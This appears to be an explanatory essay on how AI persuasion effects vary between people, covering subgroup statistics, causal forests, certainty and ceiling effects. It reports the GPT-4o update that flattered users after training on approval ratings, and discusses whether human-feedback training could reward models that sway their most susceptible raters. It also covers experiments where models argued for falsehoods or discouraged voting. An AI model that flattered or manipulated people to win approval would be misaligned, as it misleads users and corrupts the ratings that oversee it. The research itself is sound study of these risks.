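# Who is most easily persuaded by AI, and whether a system trained on human feedback needs to sway only them

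## What does an average persuasion effect leave out?

AI persuasion is the influence of AI-generated messages or conversations on what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers usually measure it with randomized experiments using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They randomly assign some people to talk with a model that argues for a position, then compare their opinions with those of people who didn't. The main result is normally a single number, the average effect.

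Two groups can have the same average effect even if everyone in one shifts slightly, while in the other a few people shift a very long way and the rest don't move. This difference matters to anyone who wants to influence a group, and to developers who train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers. If some raters are much easier to sway than others, training might favor a model that sways those raters, even if it has no effect on anyone else.

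### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a large version of the usual design, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 707 political issues. Leaving aside their comparisons between models and between styles of argument, it went like this:

1. Each participant passes a short writing test, supplies basic demographic details and receives one political issue at random.
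2. The participant answers three questions about that issue on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. A random draw puts the participant in the persuasion group or in the control group.
4. People in the persuasion group exchange messages with a model whose instructions tell it to argue for a set position. The conversation runs for 2 to 10 turns (the average was 7 turns and 9 minutes). People in the control group have no persuasive conversation.
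5. Everyone answers the same three questions again. The researchers take the mean final rating in the persuasion group and subtract the mean final rating in the control group.

Measuring a persuasion effect requires a control group, because people's ratings can change for other reasons. They may think about the issue again, read the question more carefully the second time, or guess what the researchers hope to see. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the mean rating on a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 100 ("strongly support") rose 10.67 points, from 50.06 before the chat to 60.73 after it. That rise alone doesn't measure the effect, because ratings might have risen anyway. Random assignment puts stubborn and trusting people in both groups in roughly equal proportions, so the control group's final ratings can be used to estimate what the persuasion group would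 have answered without the persuasion.

Ratings are fairly stable when nobody is arguing. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on voice conversations, included people who had no conversation with an AI at all, and their first and second ratings correlated at .94, where 1 would mean that the second rating followed exactly from the first. But .94 still leaves room for individual wobble. If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of .94 means that a person's second answer typically lands 8 or 9 points away from where the first answer would predict. So someone who goes from 50 to 58 after talking to a chatbot may have done so without being persuaded of anything. (Wobble of this kind largely cancels out in the mean of a big group, which is one reason researchers report means.)

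*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found an average effect of 13.9 points, compared with people who chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

### Average, individual and subgroup effects

Statisticians have a standard notation for all this, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out. Write Yᵢ(1) for the final rating that person i would give after the persuasive conversation, and Yᵢ(0) for the final rating that the same person would give in the comparison condition. The individual effect is the difference between them:

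Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Suppose Ana's final rating would be 70 after a persuasive conversation and 55 after a chat about gardening. The individual effect on her is 15 points, whatever her starting rating was.

Nobody can observe this number, because Ana has only one of the two conversations and so gives only one of the two ratings. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Having Ana do both conversations doesn't reliably solve it, because the first may change how she responds to the second.

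The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over everyone in the population, where E stands for that mean:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Researchers can estimate the average effect because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, that is, E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The persuasion group gives an estimate of the first term and the control group gives an estimate of the second, so researchers don't need both ratings from the same person.

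The trick works for means and for little else. One example from Wang and colleagues is the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who would act after persuasion among those who would not have acted without it. Suppose 40% of the control group supports a policy and 50% of the persuasion group does. The conversation may have won over 10% of the population and lost nobody, which would mean it converted one in six of those who would not otherwise have supported the policy. Or it may have won over 30% and driven away 20%, which would mean it converted half of them. Both cases produce the same data. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the same people would answer with and without the conversation, which even a perfect randomized experiment doesn't record.

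Between the individual and the whole population lie subgroup effects. A subgroup effect is the average effect among people who share some trait X that researchers measured before the conversation:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

To estimate the persuasion effect among people with high trust in AI, researchers compare those in the persuasion group with those in the control group. If the effect is 8 points among people with high trust and 2 points among people with low trust, then trust is a moderator, a trait that predicts a larger or smaller effect. If each group makes up half the population, the average effect is 5 points.

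A subgroup effect is still an average. An effect of 8 points among high-trust people could mean that each of them moves 8 points, or that one in six moves 48 points and the others don't move. Splitting people by traits gets closer to individual effects only to the extent that the measured traits predict who moves. The people of most concern here are in the tail, the small share with the largest individual effects, and they may not have any questionnaire answer in common.

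The people who are easily persuaded may not be the same each time. Here, a person is susceptible if the effect on them is large in a given setting, with a particular topic, model and style of argument. Someone might be easy to persuade about bus fares but impossible to persuade about abortion.

### Three populations with the same average

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, drew sets of four graphs with the same average effect but very different individual effects. Their first set shows a constant effect, one that varies a little, one that varies a lot and goes in both directions, and one that is usually zero but occasionally large. The three invented populations below follow the same idea, each with an average effect of 5 points.

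| Population | Individual effects | Total movement per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | Everyone moves 5 points toward the position | 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 |
| Concentrated | 10% move 50 points toward it, 90% don't move | 100 × 50 = 5,000 |
| Two-way | 60% move 15 points toward it, 40% move 10 points away | 600 × 15 − 400 × 10 = 5,000 |

In the uniform population, a would-be influencer gains nothing by choosing whom to talk to, because every conversation raises a person's rating by 5 points. The effect of that increase depends on how many people start close to a threshold that matters. If people vote for a proposal whenever their rating is above 50, the increase changes the votes only of those who started less than 5 points below 50, which is about one person in twenty if ratings are spread evenly along the scale. That could decide a close referendum, but it wouldn't win over anyone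 who firmly opposed the proposal.

In the concentrated population, one conversation in ten raises someone's view by 50 points, and the other nine have no effect. Because the scale ends at 100, everyone who moves must have started at 50 or below, as an opponent or undecided, and must finish at the midpoint or above. An influencer who could pick these people out in advance would need 100 conversations to produce the same total change that takes 1,000 in the uniform population. One who can't pick them out has to talk to everyone, but that can still work for some purposes. Someone selling a fraudulent investment, for example, needs a few completely convinced buyers and has no use for a thousand people who feel 5 points warmer about it.

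In the two-way population, talking to all 1,000 people yields a net gain of 5,000 points and leaves 400 people more opposed than they would have been. Talking only to the 600 who respond well yields 9,000 points from fewer conversations, so here it mostly helps to know whom not to talk to.

The same ambiguity turns up in medicine. Gelman and colleagues describe a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so the effect on any one patient can't be 25 points. Out of 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250 and make no difference to the other 750, or it might save 350 and kill 100. They also point out that an average effect depends partly on who took part. A study of the concentrated population would correctly find an average of 10 points among its own participants if it happened to recruit twice the usual share of movable people,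 and 1 point if it recruited a fifth of the usual share.

I don't think anyone believes that real people divide as neatly as this.

Real populations presumably mix all three patterns, but an average alone doesn't show in what proportions. An average effect of 13.9 points is equally consistent with everyone moving about 14 points and with 28% of people moving 50 points while the rest don't move.

### How human ratings train a model

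Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect human judgments of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judgments may come from paid annotators, who typically see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, or from ordinary users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

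The most common reward model gives each answer a score r and calculates the probability that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Developers fit the model by adjusting the scores until these probabilities match evaluators' choices. Each answer gets a single score based on many people's choices, which mostly hides the differences between evaluators. Lambert calls this score at best a proxy for what developers want, and warns of over-optimization, where training keeps raising the score after the answers have stopped improving.

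An answer can earn a higher rating by being better or by changing how the evaluator judges it, for instance through flattery or a confident but wrong explanation. Training makes both kinds of answer more likely, whether or not the model intends to manipulate anyone. If evaluators resemble the uniform population, a manipulative answer gains a little approval from all of them, while in the concentrated population it gains a lot from a few people and most evaluators' judgments don't change. Whether training rewards the second pattern as much as the first depends on how developers combine the ratings.

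OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the company's early assessment was that this, combined with other changes, may have tipped the model toward pleasing people. Tests on a small number of users before launch had looked good, but they relied on aggregate measures, which can rise because everyone is slightly happier or because some users are much happier. The episode is decent evidence that training on approval can reward agreeableness, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by user, so it doesn't show which users' approval had that effect.

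An average effect leaves two questions open. The first is how much people differ in their response to AI persuasion, and whether anyone can predict who will be swayed most. The second is whether a model that influenced only its most susceptible evaluators would change what training rewards. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Even if people differ enormously, the few who are easily swayed could be outvoted by everyone else. Modest differences could still give an advantage to a model that adapts its answers to the person reading them.

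## How do researchers test whether some people are more persuadable than others?

Researchers can't observe the effect on any one person, so they compare the effects on different subgroups. The simplest test compares two subgroups that differ in a single trait. Newer methods search many traits at once for the combination that best predicts the effect. With any of these methods, showing that an effect differs between people usually takes many more participants than showing that it exists.

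### Comparing two subgroups

Suppose researchers suspect that people who trust AI are easier to persuade. They ask about trust before the conversation, then fit this regression to everyone's final ratings:

Y = β₀ + β₁W + β₂G + β₃(W × G) + error

Y is the final rating. W is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for people in the control group. G is 1 for people with high trust in AI and 0 for people with low trust. Filling in the zeros and ones gives the mean rating for each combination of group and trust level.

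| | Control | Persuasion | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low trust | β₀ | β₀ + β₁ | β₁ |
| High trust | β₀ + β₂ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ | β₁ + β₃ |

The interaction coefficient, β₃, is the difference between the two subgroup effects. In the earlier example, where the effects are 2 and 8 points, β₃ is 6. It's easy to confuse with β₂, the gap between high-trust and low-trust people in the control group. People who trust AI may like a policy more to begin with, whether or not they change their minds more easily.

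For a trait with many levels, β₃ is the change in the effect for each step up in the trait, and researchers often make one step equal to one standard deviation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a model argue for one of two candidates in Canada's federal election, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. On a 100-point preference scale, people who heard the case for Poilievre ended up 10.0 points closer to him than people who heard the case for Carney. The estimated effect was larger for people who already leaned toward Poilievre, with a β₃ of 1.1 points per standard deviation of starting preference. The 95% confidence interval for β₃ ran from −1.5 to 3.7, so the effect might instead have been slightly smaller for those people.

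Researchers have to measure a trait such as trust in AI before the conversation, because the conversation can change it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In their first study, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a 7-point scale when the model promoted the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against it. A researcher who measured trust only afterwards might conclude that trusting people are easy to persuade, when being persuaded had increased their trust.

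Another mistake is to test each subgroup separately and compare which results are statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value (the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero) is below .05. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, hearing the case for Trump made Trump supporters say they were more likely to vote, but the effect was smaller for those who already planned to. It fell by 2.6 points per standard deviation of initial voting likelihood (p = .025). Among Harris supporters who heard the case for Harris, it fell by 1.8 points (p = .095). These results don't show that initial likelihood matters for only one party's supporters, because the two figures differ by only 0.8 points and the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.6. Data Colada, a blog about research methods,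 lists this fallacy as one reason why so many interaction studies seem to succeed.

### How large a difference can an experiment detect?

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 people in a persuasion group and 1,000 in a control group, and their final ratings have a residual standard deviation σ of 20 points. This is the spread that remains after the regression accounts for starting ratings and other known differences. The mean of n ratings has a variance of σ²/n, and the variance of the difference between two groups' means is the sum of the variances of those means.

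The average effect compares two means of 1,000 people each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/1,000 + σ²/1,000) = 2σ/√N ≈ 0.9 points.

Now split the sample into two equal subgroups, such as high and low trust. The interaction combines four means of 500 people each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/500) = 4σ/√N ≈ 1.8 points.

An estimate counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It has an 80% chance of being significant (called 80% power) if the true value is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.84 beyond that threshold. The smallest average effect that this experiment can reliably detect is therefore about 2.5 points, and the smallest difference between subgroups is about 5.

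The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives a rule of thumb from this. Suppose the average effect is 2.5 points and the subgroups differ by half as much, with an effect of about 3.1 points in one and 1.9 in the other. Because the difference is half the size of the average effect and has twice the standard error, it is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.8 for the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of 4 takes 4² = 16 times as many people, or 32,000 instead of 2,000.

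With the original 2,000 people, the chance of detecting that difference is about 10%. Only estimates above 3.5 points would be significant, and those would average about 4.3 points when the true difference is 1.25. A literature of small studies can therefore contain moderators whose effects look large but mostly reflect luck.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumption that the difference is half the average effect. Gelman gives other cases, which look like this for an average effect of 2.5 points:

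| Effects in the two subgroups | Difference | People needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 and 1.9 | 1.25 | 32,000 |
| 3.75 and 1.25 | 2.5 | 8,000 |
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 2,000 |

The rule also assumes that the study was barely large enough to detect the average effect. Some AI persuasion studies are larger than that. If the average effect is 10 points, 2,000 people are enough to detect a subgroup difference half that size. Noise also varies between experiments. The standard errors in Lin and colleagues imply a residual standard deviation of about 18 points in the Canadian experiment but only about 10.5 in the American one. Even so, the American experiment, with 2,306 people, could reliably detect a difference between two equally sized subgroups only if it was about 2.5 points or more, which is nearly as large as the average effect of 2.9 points.

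Differences are even harder to detect when the subgroup is small, which is a problem for researchers looking for a susceptible minority. If only 10% of the 2,000 people in the worked example have the trait, the standard error of the difference rises to 3 points, and the smallest detectable difference rises to more than 8 points.

### Testing many traits

Researchers usually test more than one trait. In the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues used 19, including age, income, religious belief, political interest and trust in AI. If none of them made any difference to persuasion and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. In the worked example with 2,000 people, the largest of the 19 differences would typically be almost 4 points by chance alone.

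The number of traits tested understates the risk of a false positive, because researchers can split people by each trait in several ways. Data Colada jokes about a researcher who finds no significant interaction (p = .14), then splits people at the median of their fathers' ages and gets p = .048.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *Chapter 4 HTE I*, part of an online tutorial on treatment effects that vary between people, applies it to a survey experiment that asked some respondents about government spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". The wording changed their answers a great deal. The tutorial tests whether this effect differs between people with different political views, which takes seven comparisons. One has a p-value of .029 before the correction and .205 after it. The strongest have p-values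 so small that multiplying by seven makes no practical difference.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real differences harder to detect. With 19 tests, a Bonferroni correction raises the smallest detectable difference in the worked example from 5 points to about 7. Many researchers prefer a less strict method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant. Either method can raise p-values substantially. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment with personalized AI stories about policy risks, one exploratory analysis tested whether people's attitudes to AI were related to the size of the effect. Its p-value was .297 before correction and .684 after.

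Researchers can also preregister an analysis by publishing the hypothesis and the exact test before they see the data, so that a p-value of .03 can be taken at face value. In an exploratory analysis they choose the test afterwards, and the same p-value may be the lowest of dozens they could have calculated. The usual advice is to treat an exploratory finding as a hypothesis for the next experiment. Subgroup results are common enough for this to matter. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, found at least one in 76 of 189 trials in leading economics journals.

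A drawback of preregistration is that researchers can only plan tests for differences they anticipate. If the most persuadable people turn out to be young men who distrust newspapers, the planned tests will probably miss them.

### Causal forests

A causal forest is a machine-learning method for finding such combinations. Wager and Athey (2015) set it out in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, and most researchers now run it with a free software package called grf. It consists of many decision trees. To grow one tree, the algorithm takes a random part of the sample and considers ways of dividing people in two by one trait, such as trust in AI above or below 5, or age above or below 40. For each division it estimates the effect on both sides and calculates a score, which the grf guide gives as

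n₁ × n₂ × (τ₁ − τ₂)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on each side and τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimated effects. The algorithm keeps the division with the highest score, then repeats the process on each side until the groups are small. These final groups are called leaves.

The score is higher when the effects in the two groups differ more and when the groups are closer in size. Suppose 1,000 people have an average effect of 5 points. Splitting them into halves with effects of 8 and 2 points scores 500 × 500 × 6², or 9 million. Separating 100 people with an effect of 14 points from 900 with an effect of 4 scores 100 × 900 × 10², which is also 9 million. So a forest can identify a susceptible tenth of the population if some recorded trait separates them from everyone else and the effect on them is much larger.

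A slightly different sample might produce a tree with quite different divisions, so the software grows many trees. To predict the effect for a particular person, it compares treated and untreated participants, giving the most weight to those who most often share a leaf with that person.

The algorithm has the same weakness as a researcher who tries 19 traits and reports the best. It picks the division with the biggest apparent difference, and part of that difference is luck. Wager and Athey address this with a method they call honesty, which uses half of each tree's data to choose the divisions and the other half to make the estimates. A division that scored well by luck in the first half will show little or no difference in the second. No data is wasted overall, because each tree halves its sample afresh and everyone's data is used for both purposes across the forest.

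The output is a predicted effect for every participant. Each prediction estimates the average effect among people with similar recorded traits, often very noisily, so a plot of the predictions doesn't show individual effects. *Chapter 4 HTE I* warns against using such a plot to judge whether people differ, because a wide spread may be noise and a narrow one may mean that the sample was too small. Rehill (2024), in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest*, reviewed 133 published papers and found this kind of plot among the most common ways to present results.

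Researchers also commonly rank traits by "variable importance". The grf documentation defines this as a weighted count of how often the trees used a trait to divide people, with early divisions counting more. The score doesn't show how many points on the rating scale a trait accounts for, or whether people with more of the trait are easier or harder to persuade. If two traits are closely related, such as age and years of work experience, the trees may mostly use one of them, even if both matter equally or neither does.

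Importance scores also rank traits even if everyone responds alike. Lin and colleagues called a trait important if its score was above the mean, so at least one trait will always qualify unless all the scores are identical. They used this rule only to choose which traits to plot (trust in AI ranked first in Canada, age in Poland). They estimated the plotted effects on held-back data, which makes the plots better evidence than the ranking, and labelled the whole analysis exploratory.

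An overall test and importance scores can diverge, as in the grf guide's example of a financial education trial with about 17,000 Brazilian students. The test found no clear evidence that the forest's predictions separate students with larger and smaller effects (p = .65), yet the importance scores still ranked one trait, financial autonomy, highest. That ranking was only a hint, but a separate analysis of the trait supported it, suggesting that students with low autonomy gained more.

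### Sorting people by predicted effect

Researchers can't check a predicted effect against the real effect on that person. Chernozhukov and colleagues get around this by checking the predictions on groups:

1. Randomly divide the participants into two halves.
2. In one half, train any machine-learning model to predict the effect from people's traits. It can be a causal forest or something else.
3. Use the model to predict effects in the other half, and sort those people into, say, five groups from lowest to highest prediction.
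4. Within each group, subtract the mean rating of the control participants from that of the persuasion participants. This gives the group's actual average effect.
5. Compare the top group's effect with the bottom group's, then compare the two groups' traits to see who is in them.
6. Repeat with many random divisions and report the median results, so that nobody can pick a flattering one.

This approach is valid even if the model predicts poorly. If its predictions are worthless, the five groups are effectively random and their effects will differ only by chance. Clear differences between the groups therefore show that some people are more persuadable, and that the recorded traits help to identify them. In the tutorial's analysis of the survey experiment on "welfare", the five groups had wording effects of 44, 40, 37, 32 and 21 percentage points, with standard errors of about 1. Nearly everyone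 seems to respond to the wording, but the most responsive group responds about twice as strongly as the least responsive.

Few persuasion experiments could produce such a clear result. In the earlier example of 2,000 people and a residual standard deviation of 20, researchers use half the people to train the model and divide the other 1,000 into five groups of 200, with 100 people in each condition within each group. The standard error of the difference between the top and bottom groups is then 4 points, so the experiment can reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points or more. If researchers instead divide the sample into several parts and use each in turn as the test set, all 2,000 people can be included in the groups, and the smallest gap they can reliably detect falls to about 8 points.

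The training data and the test data have to be completely separate. In *Note on testing for heterogeneity with grf*, Coppock and Offer-Westort (2025) simulated experiments in which the treatment affected everyone identically. They tested a popular shortcut, which fits one forest to all the data and compares people with above-median and below-median predictions. The shortcut should have found significant differences 5% of the time, but it found them far more often, even though the forest was honest in the technical sense. The problem got worse as the sample grew. It disappeared when they ranked each half of the sample with a forest trained on the other half and estimated the effects without using that forest. A published comparison of "high responders" and "low responders" is hard to trust unless the researchers explain how they kept the ranking separate from the estimation.

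### What a non-significant result leaves open

Studies often report that a trait did not significantly moderate persuasion, but this does not show that the trait makes no difference. In the worked example, even if the estimated difference between high-trust and low-trust people were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −3.5 to 3.5 points. If the average effect is 5 points, the true effects could be 6.75 points in one subgroup and 3.25 in the other, making one about twice as persuadable as the other.

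A null result is more informative when it is reported with the largest difference that the data can't rule out, as Costello and colleagues do for all of theirs. For instance, they found no significant difference between how far a model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory (13.6 points) and how far it could lower it (12.1 points), but their interval includes differences of up to 4 points. The Canadian interaction with starting preference wasn't significant either, but its interval extended to 3.7 points per standard deviation. The effect could therefore differ by up to 7.4 points between someone one standard deviation below the mean and someone one above it, when the average effect was 10 points.

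Poor measurement hides differences too. If a short questionnaire puts 20% of people in the wrong half of a trait, a true difference of 5 points between the halves appears as 3. A linear interaction term can also miss a curved relationship. If people with middling trust in AI are the most persuadable, β₃ may be close to zero even though trust matters. A causal forest could find that pattern with enough data.

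None of these methods can detect differences that the recorded traits don't predict. In the concentrated population described earlier, 10% of people move 50 points. If nothing in the questionnaire sets those people apart, every subgroup has an average effect of 5 points, just as in the uniform population, however large the experiment.

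## Are people who are certain of their view harder to move?

On factual questions, people who are sure of an answer are less likely to drop it than people who are guessing, mainly when the answer is right. Confident people still drop their answers surprisingly often when a chatbot argues against them. In politics, even people who rate their views at the far ends of a scale move. It is harder to tell whether they move more or less than everyone else, because ratings can't go past the end of the scale and people don't give exactly the same rating twice.

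Certainty, extremity and importance are easy to confuse. Certainty is how sure people are that their view is correct, extremity is how far their rating is from the middle of the scale, and importance is how much they care. An economist who has read everything about a tax and concluded that it does as much good as harm might rate it 50 out of 100 and be very certain. A voter might rate it 100 out of party loyalty, without knowing or caring much about the tax. Most political experiments record extremity, but their results can easily be mistaken for evidence about certainty.

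### Confidence in factual answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured certainty directly. Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two options each time and rating their confidence from 0% (a pure guess) to 100%. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and when it reaches half its day-10 size. (The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.)

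Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again after each discussion. The researchers decided which answer the adviser would argue for, right or wrong. In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Mean confidence before the fifth conversation | Switched to the adviser's answer |
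| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | 21% | 79% |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | 23% | 89% |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, or a one-line hint | 95% | 42% (conversations only) |
| 4 | 386 adults | GPT-5, or another participant | 90% | 71% (GPT-5 only) |

The rows differ in more than confidence. In Experiment 3 the adviser always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, while in the others it was right about half the time. The experiments also varied how reliable the adviser had been earlier and whether participants found out. But within each of the four experiments, more confident people still switched less often.

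To separate confidence from truth, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant. In this analysis the odds of switching fell by about 18% for every 10 points of initial confidence. But the fall was much steeper for people who had started with the right answer. The fitted model gives these chances of switching:

| | 50% confident | 90% confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
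| Participant right, AI argues for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Participant wrong, AI argues for the right answer | 83% | 77% |
| Advantage of arguing for the truth | 1 point | 17 points |

An AI could talk moderately confident people into a falsehood about as easily as into the truth. Very confident people resisted falsehoods better, but more than half were still persuaded. For people who were wrong, the drop from 83% to 77% could be due to chance (p = .105).

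One explanation is that confident people who are right often know something about the subject and can use it to spot a bad argument. The results for hints in Experiment 3 fit this explanation. Hints gave an answer without reasons, and participants who got no feedback followed true hints 25% of the time and false ones 32%. In conversations without feedback, they followed true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. People apparently needed to hear the arguments to recognize which answers were false.

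Another explanation is that models argue worse for things they would not normally assert. Across the four experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of 1,467 where they defended the truth. The sourdough question accounted for almost half of the concessions. Excluding the conversations with concessions made the link between confidence and the truth advantage slightly stronger, so concessions don't explain the link, but weaker arguments might. The pooled analysis was also exploratory, and the experiments did not manipulate people's confidence.

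Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen hard questions, on which only 49% of answers were right overall, so confidence is presumably a better guide in everyday life. On questions this hard, though, an AI adviser could do confident people a lot of good or a lot of harm. Of 100 answers given with that much confidence, 55 would be right. By the figures above, an AI that always argued for the truth would correct about 35 of the 45 mistakes, leaving 90 right answers. An AI that always argued for the falsehood would overturn about 33 of the 55 right answers, leaving 22.

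None of these percentages is an average effect, because nobody answered the questions a second time without advice. Unsure people might have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues allow for this with an assumption: someone with confidence c, written as a fraction, would switch by chance with probability

(1 − c) / 2

The rate of switching expected by chance is 25% at 50% confidence and 5% at 90%. Subtracting it from the pooled figures shows that people who were right switched 57 percentage points more often than chance when they were moderately confident and 55 points more often when they were very confident, which is nearly the same. Among people who were wrong, the figure rose from 58 points to 72, so by this measure the very confident ones were easier to persuade.

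The formula probably overstates how often people change their minds without advice, since many would repeat their first guess. If nobody did change their mind without advice, the whole drop from 82% to 60% would reflect greater resistance. A group that answered twice with no advice would have shown the actual rate. The 17-point advantage for the truth is more reliable, because the assumed chance of switching is the same whether a person's first answer was right or wrong.

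### Headroom

Headroom is how far a person's answer can still move in the direction argued for. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who starts at 50 can rise by 50 points and someone who starts at 98 can rise by 2. Suppose a conversation would strengthen everybody's support by 10 points if the scale had no end. The measured effect would be 10 points for the person at 50 and 2 points for the person at 98, although the argument persuaded both equally. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and it makes people with strong views look resistant.

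The election experiments by Lin and colleagues show how large the problem can be. In the US experiment, participants rated their candidate preference and their likelihood of voting, then had a three-round conversation with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model also encouraged its candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. At least half of the Trump supporters had already rated their likelihood of voting at 100 before the conversation.

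Among Trump supporters whose stated likelihood of voting began below 100, those who heard the case for Trump ended 4.0 points higher than those who heard the case for Harris. Among those who began at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Harris supporters who heard the case for Harris ended 5.2 points higher than those who heard the case for Trump if they began below 100, and 0.5 points higher if they began at 100. People who began at 100 couldn't go any higher, so the small differences among them can only come from people in the comparison group who went down. These differences therefore aren't good evidence that the most committed voters were immune to encouragement.

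In other studies, people with strong views have more headroom. Jones and colleagues also measured how far confidence shifted toward the adviser's answer on a 100-point scale. Someone who was 95% sure of the opposite answer had 97.5 points of headroom, while someone who was 23% sure had 61.5. The table compares the fifth conversations in Experiments 2 and 3, using only participants who got no feedback.

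| | Unsure (Experiment 2) | Very sure (Experiment 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 89% | 44% |
| Mean shift toward the AI's answer | 45 points | 39 points |
| Shift as a share of headroom | 73% | 40% |

The certain and unsure groups moved by almost the same number of points, but the unsure group was twice as likely to switch sides. The right measure depends on the purpose. A salesperson needs the customer to switch, while someone who wants to weaken people's trust in a newspaper may be content to move them by some points.

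Headroom also explains some of the gap between this study's very large effects and the roughly 10 points typical elsewhere. Most experiments include people who already agree with the AI and so have little room to move toward its answer. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants who had disagreed with the AI's answer moved 53 points toward it, while those who had agreed moved 8 points away.

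Comparing two opposite persuasion conditions can hide headroom altogether. On the Canadian preference scale, 0 stood for Carney and 100 for Poilievre. Suppose each conversation moves people 10% of the way toward the end it argues for:

| Starting preference | After the case for Carney | After the case for Poilievre | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| 90 | 81 | 91 | 10 |

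The first voter moves 9 points when the model argues for Poilievre and the second moves 1, but the measured effect is 10 for both because the room to move in the two directions always adds up to 100. This is one reason to interpret cautiously the small interactions between persuasion and starting preference in Canada (1.1 points per standard deviation), the United States (0.8) and Poland (2.1). They don't show whether opponents of a candidate are easier to move toward that candidate than supporters are.

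When Lin and colleagues looked at each side separately, opponents of the model's candidate moved further than supporters. But most supporters started at or very near the end of the scale, so they had little room to move. Referees raised this ceiling effect, and in the published review correspondence, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers agreed that it probably shrinks the estimates. The opponents' movement is evidence that people listen to arguments for a candidate they oppose, but it doesn't show that they are more open to argument than supporters.

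### Regression to the mean

A rating of 100 partly reflects a person's lasting opinion and partly their mood or a careless click. The next time, the lasting part remains and the rest is drawn afresh, so people who gave extreme answers tend to give slightly less extreme ones. If the spread of ratings stays the same and r is the correlation between the first and second ratings, then on average

second rating = mean + r × (first rating − mean)

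With a mean of 50 and the correlation of .94 between first and second answers from the voice experiment described earlier, people who first answer 100 average 97 the second time, and people who first answer 0 average 3. With a less stable question and a correlation of .8, they average 90 and 10. An AI that argued for one end of the scale on that question and had no effect would seem to have moved its firmest opponents 10 points toward its position and its firmest supporters 10 points away from it.

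In Canada, among Carney supporters who heard the case for Carney, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points for those who had put it below 100 and fell by 1.2 for those who had put it at 100. Regression to the mean may explain both changes, since it would produce them even if the conversation had neither motivated hesitant voters nor irritated committed ones. Carney supporters who heard the case for Poilievre ended up almost exactly as likely to vote as those who heard the case for Carney, with a difference of 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.7). A modest real effect on hesitant voters remains possible. Lin and colleagues attributed a similar fall among committed Polish voters to regression to the mean.

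Comparing randomly assigned groups solves this problem, because people who start at 100 drift down in both groups. It doesn't remove ceiling effects, because a person at 100 still can't score any higher. Arguing against people's starting positions avoids those effects, because everyone with an extreme view then has plenty of room to move.

### Extreme views on a ballot measure

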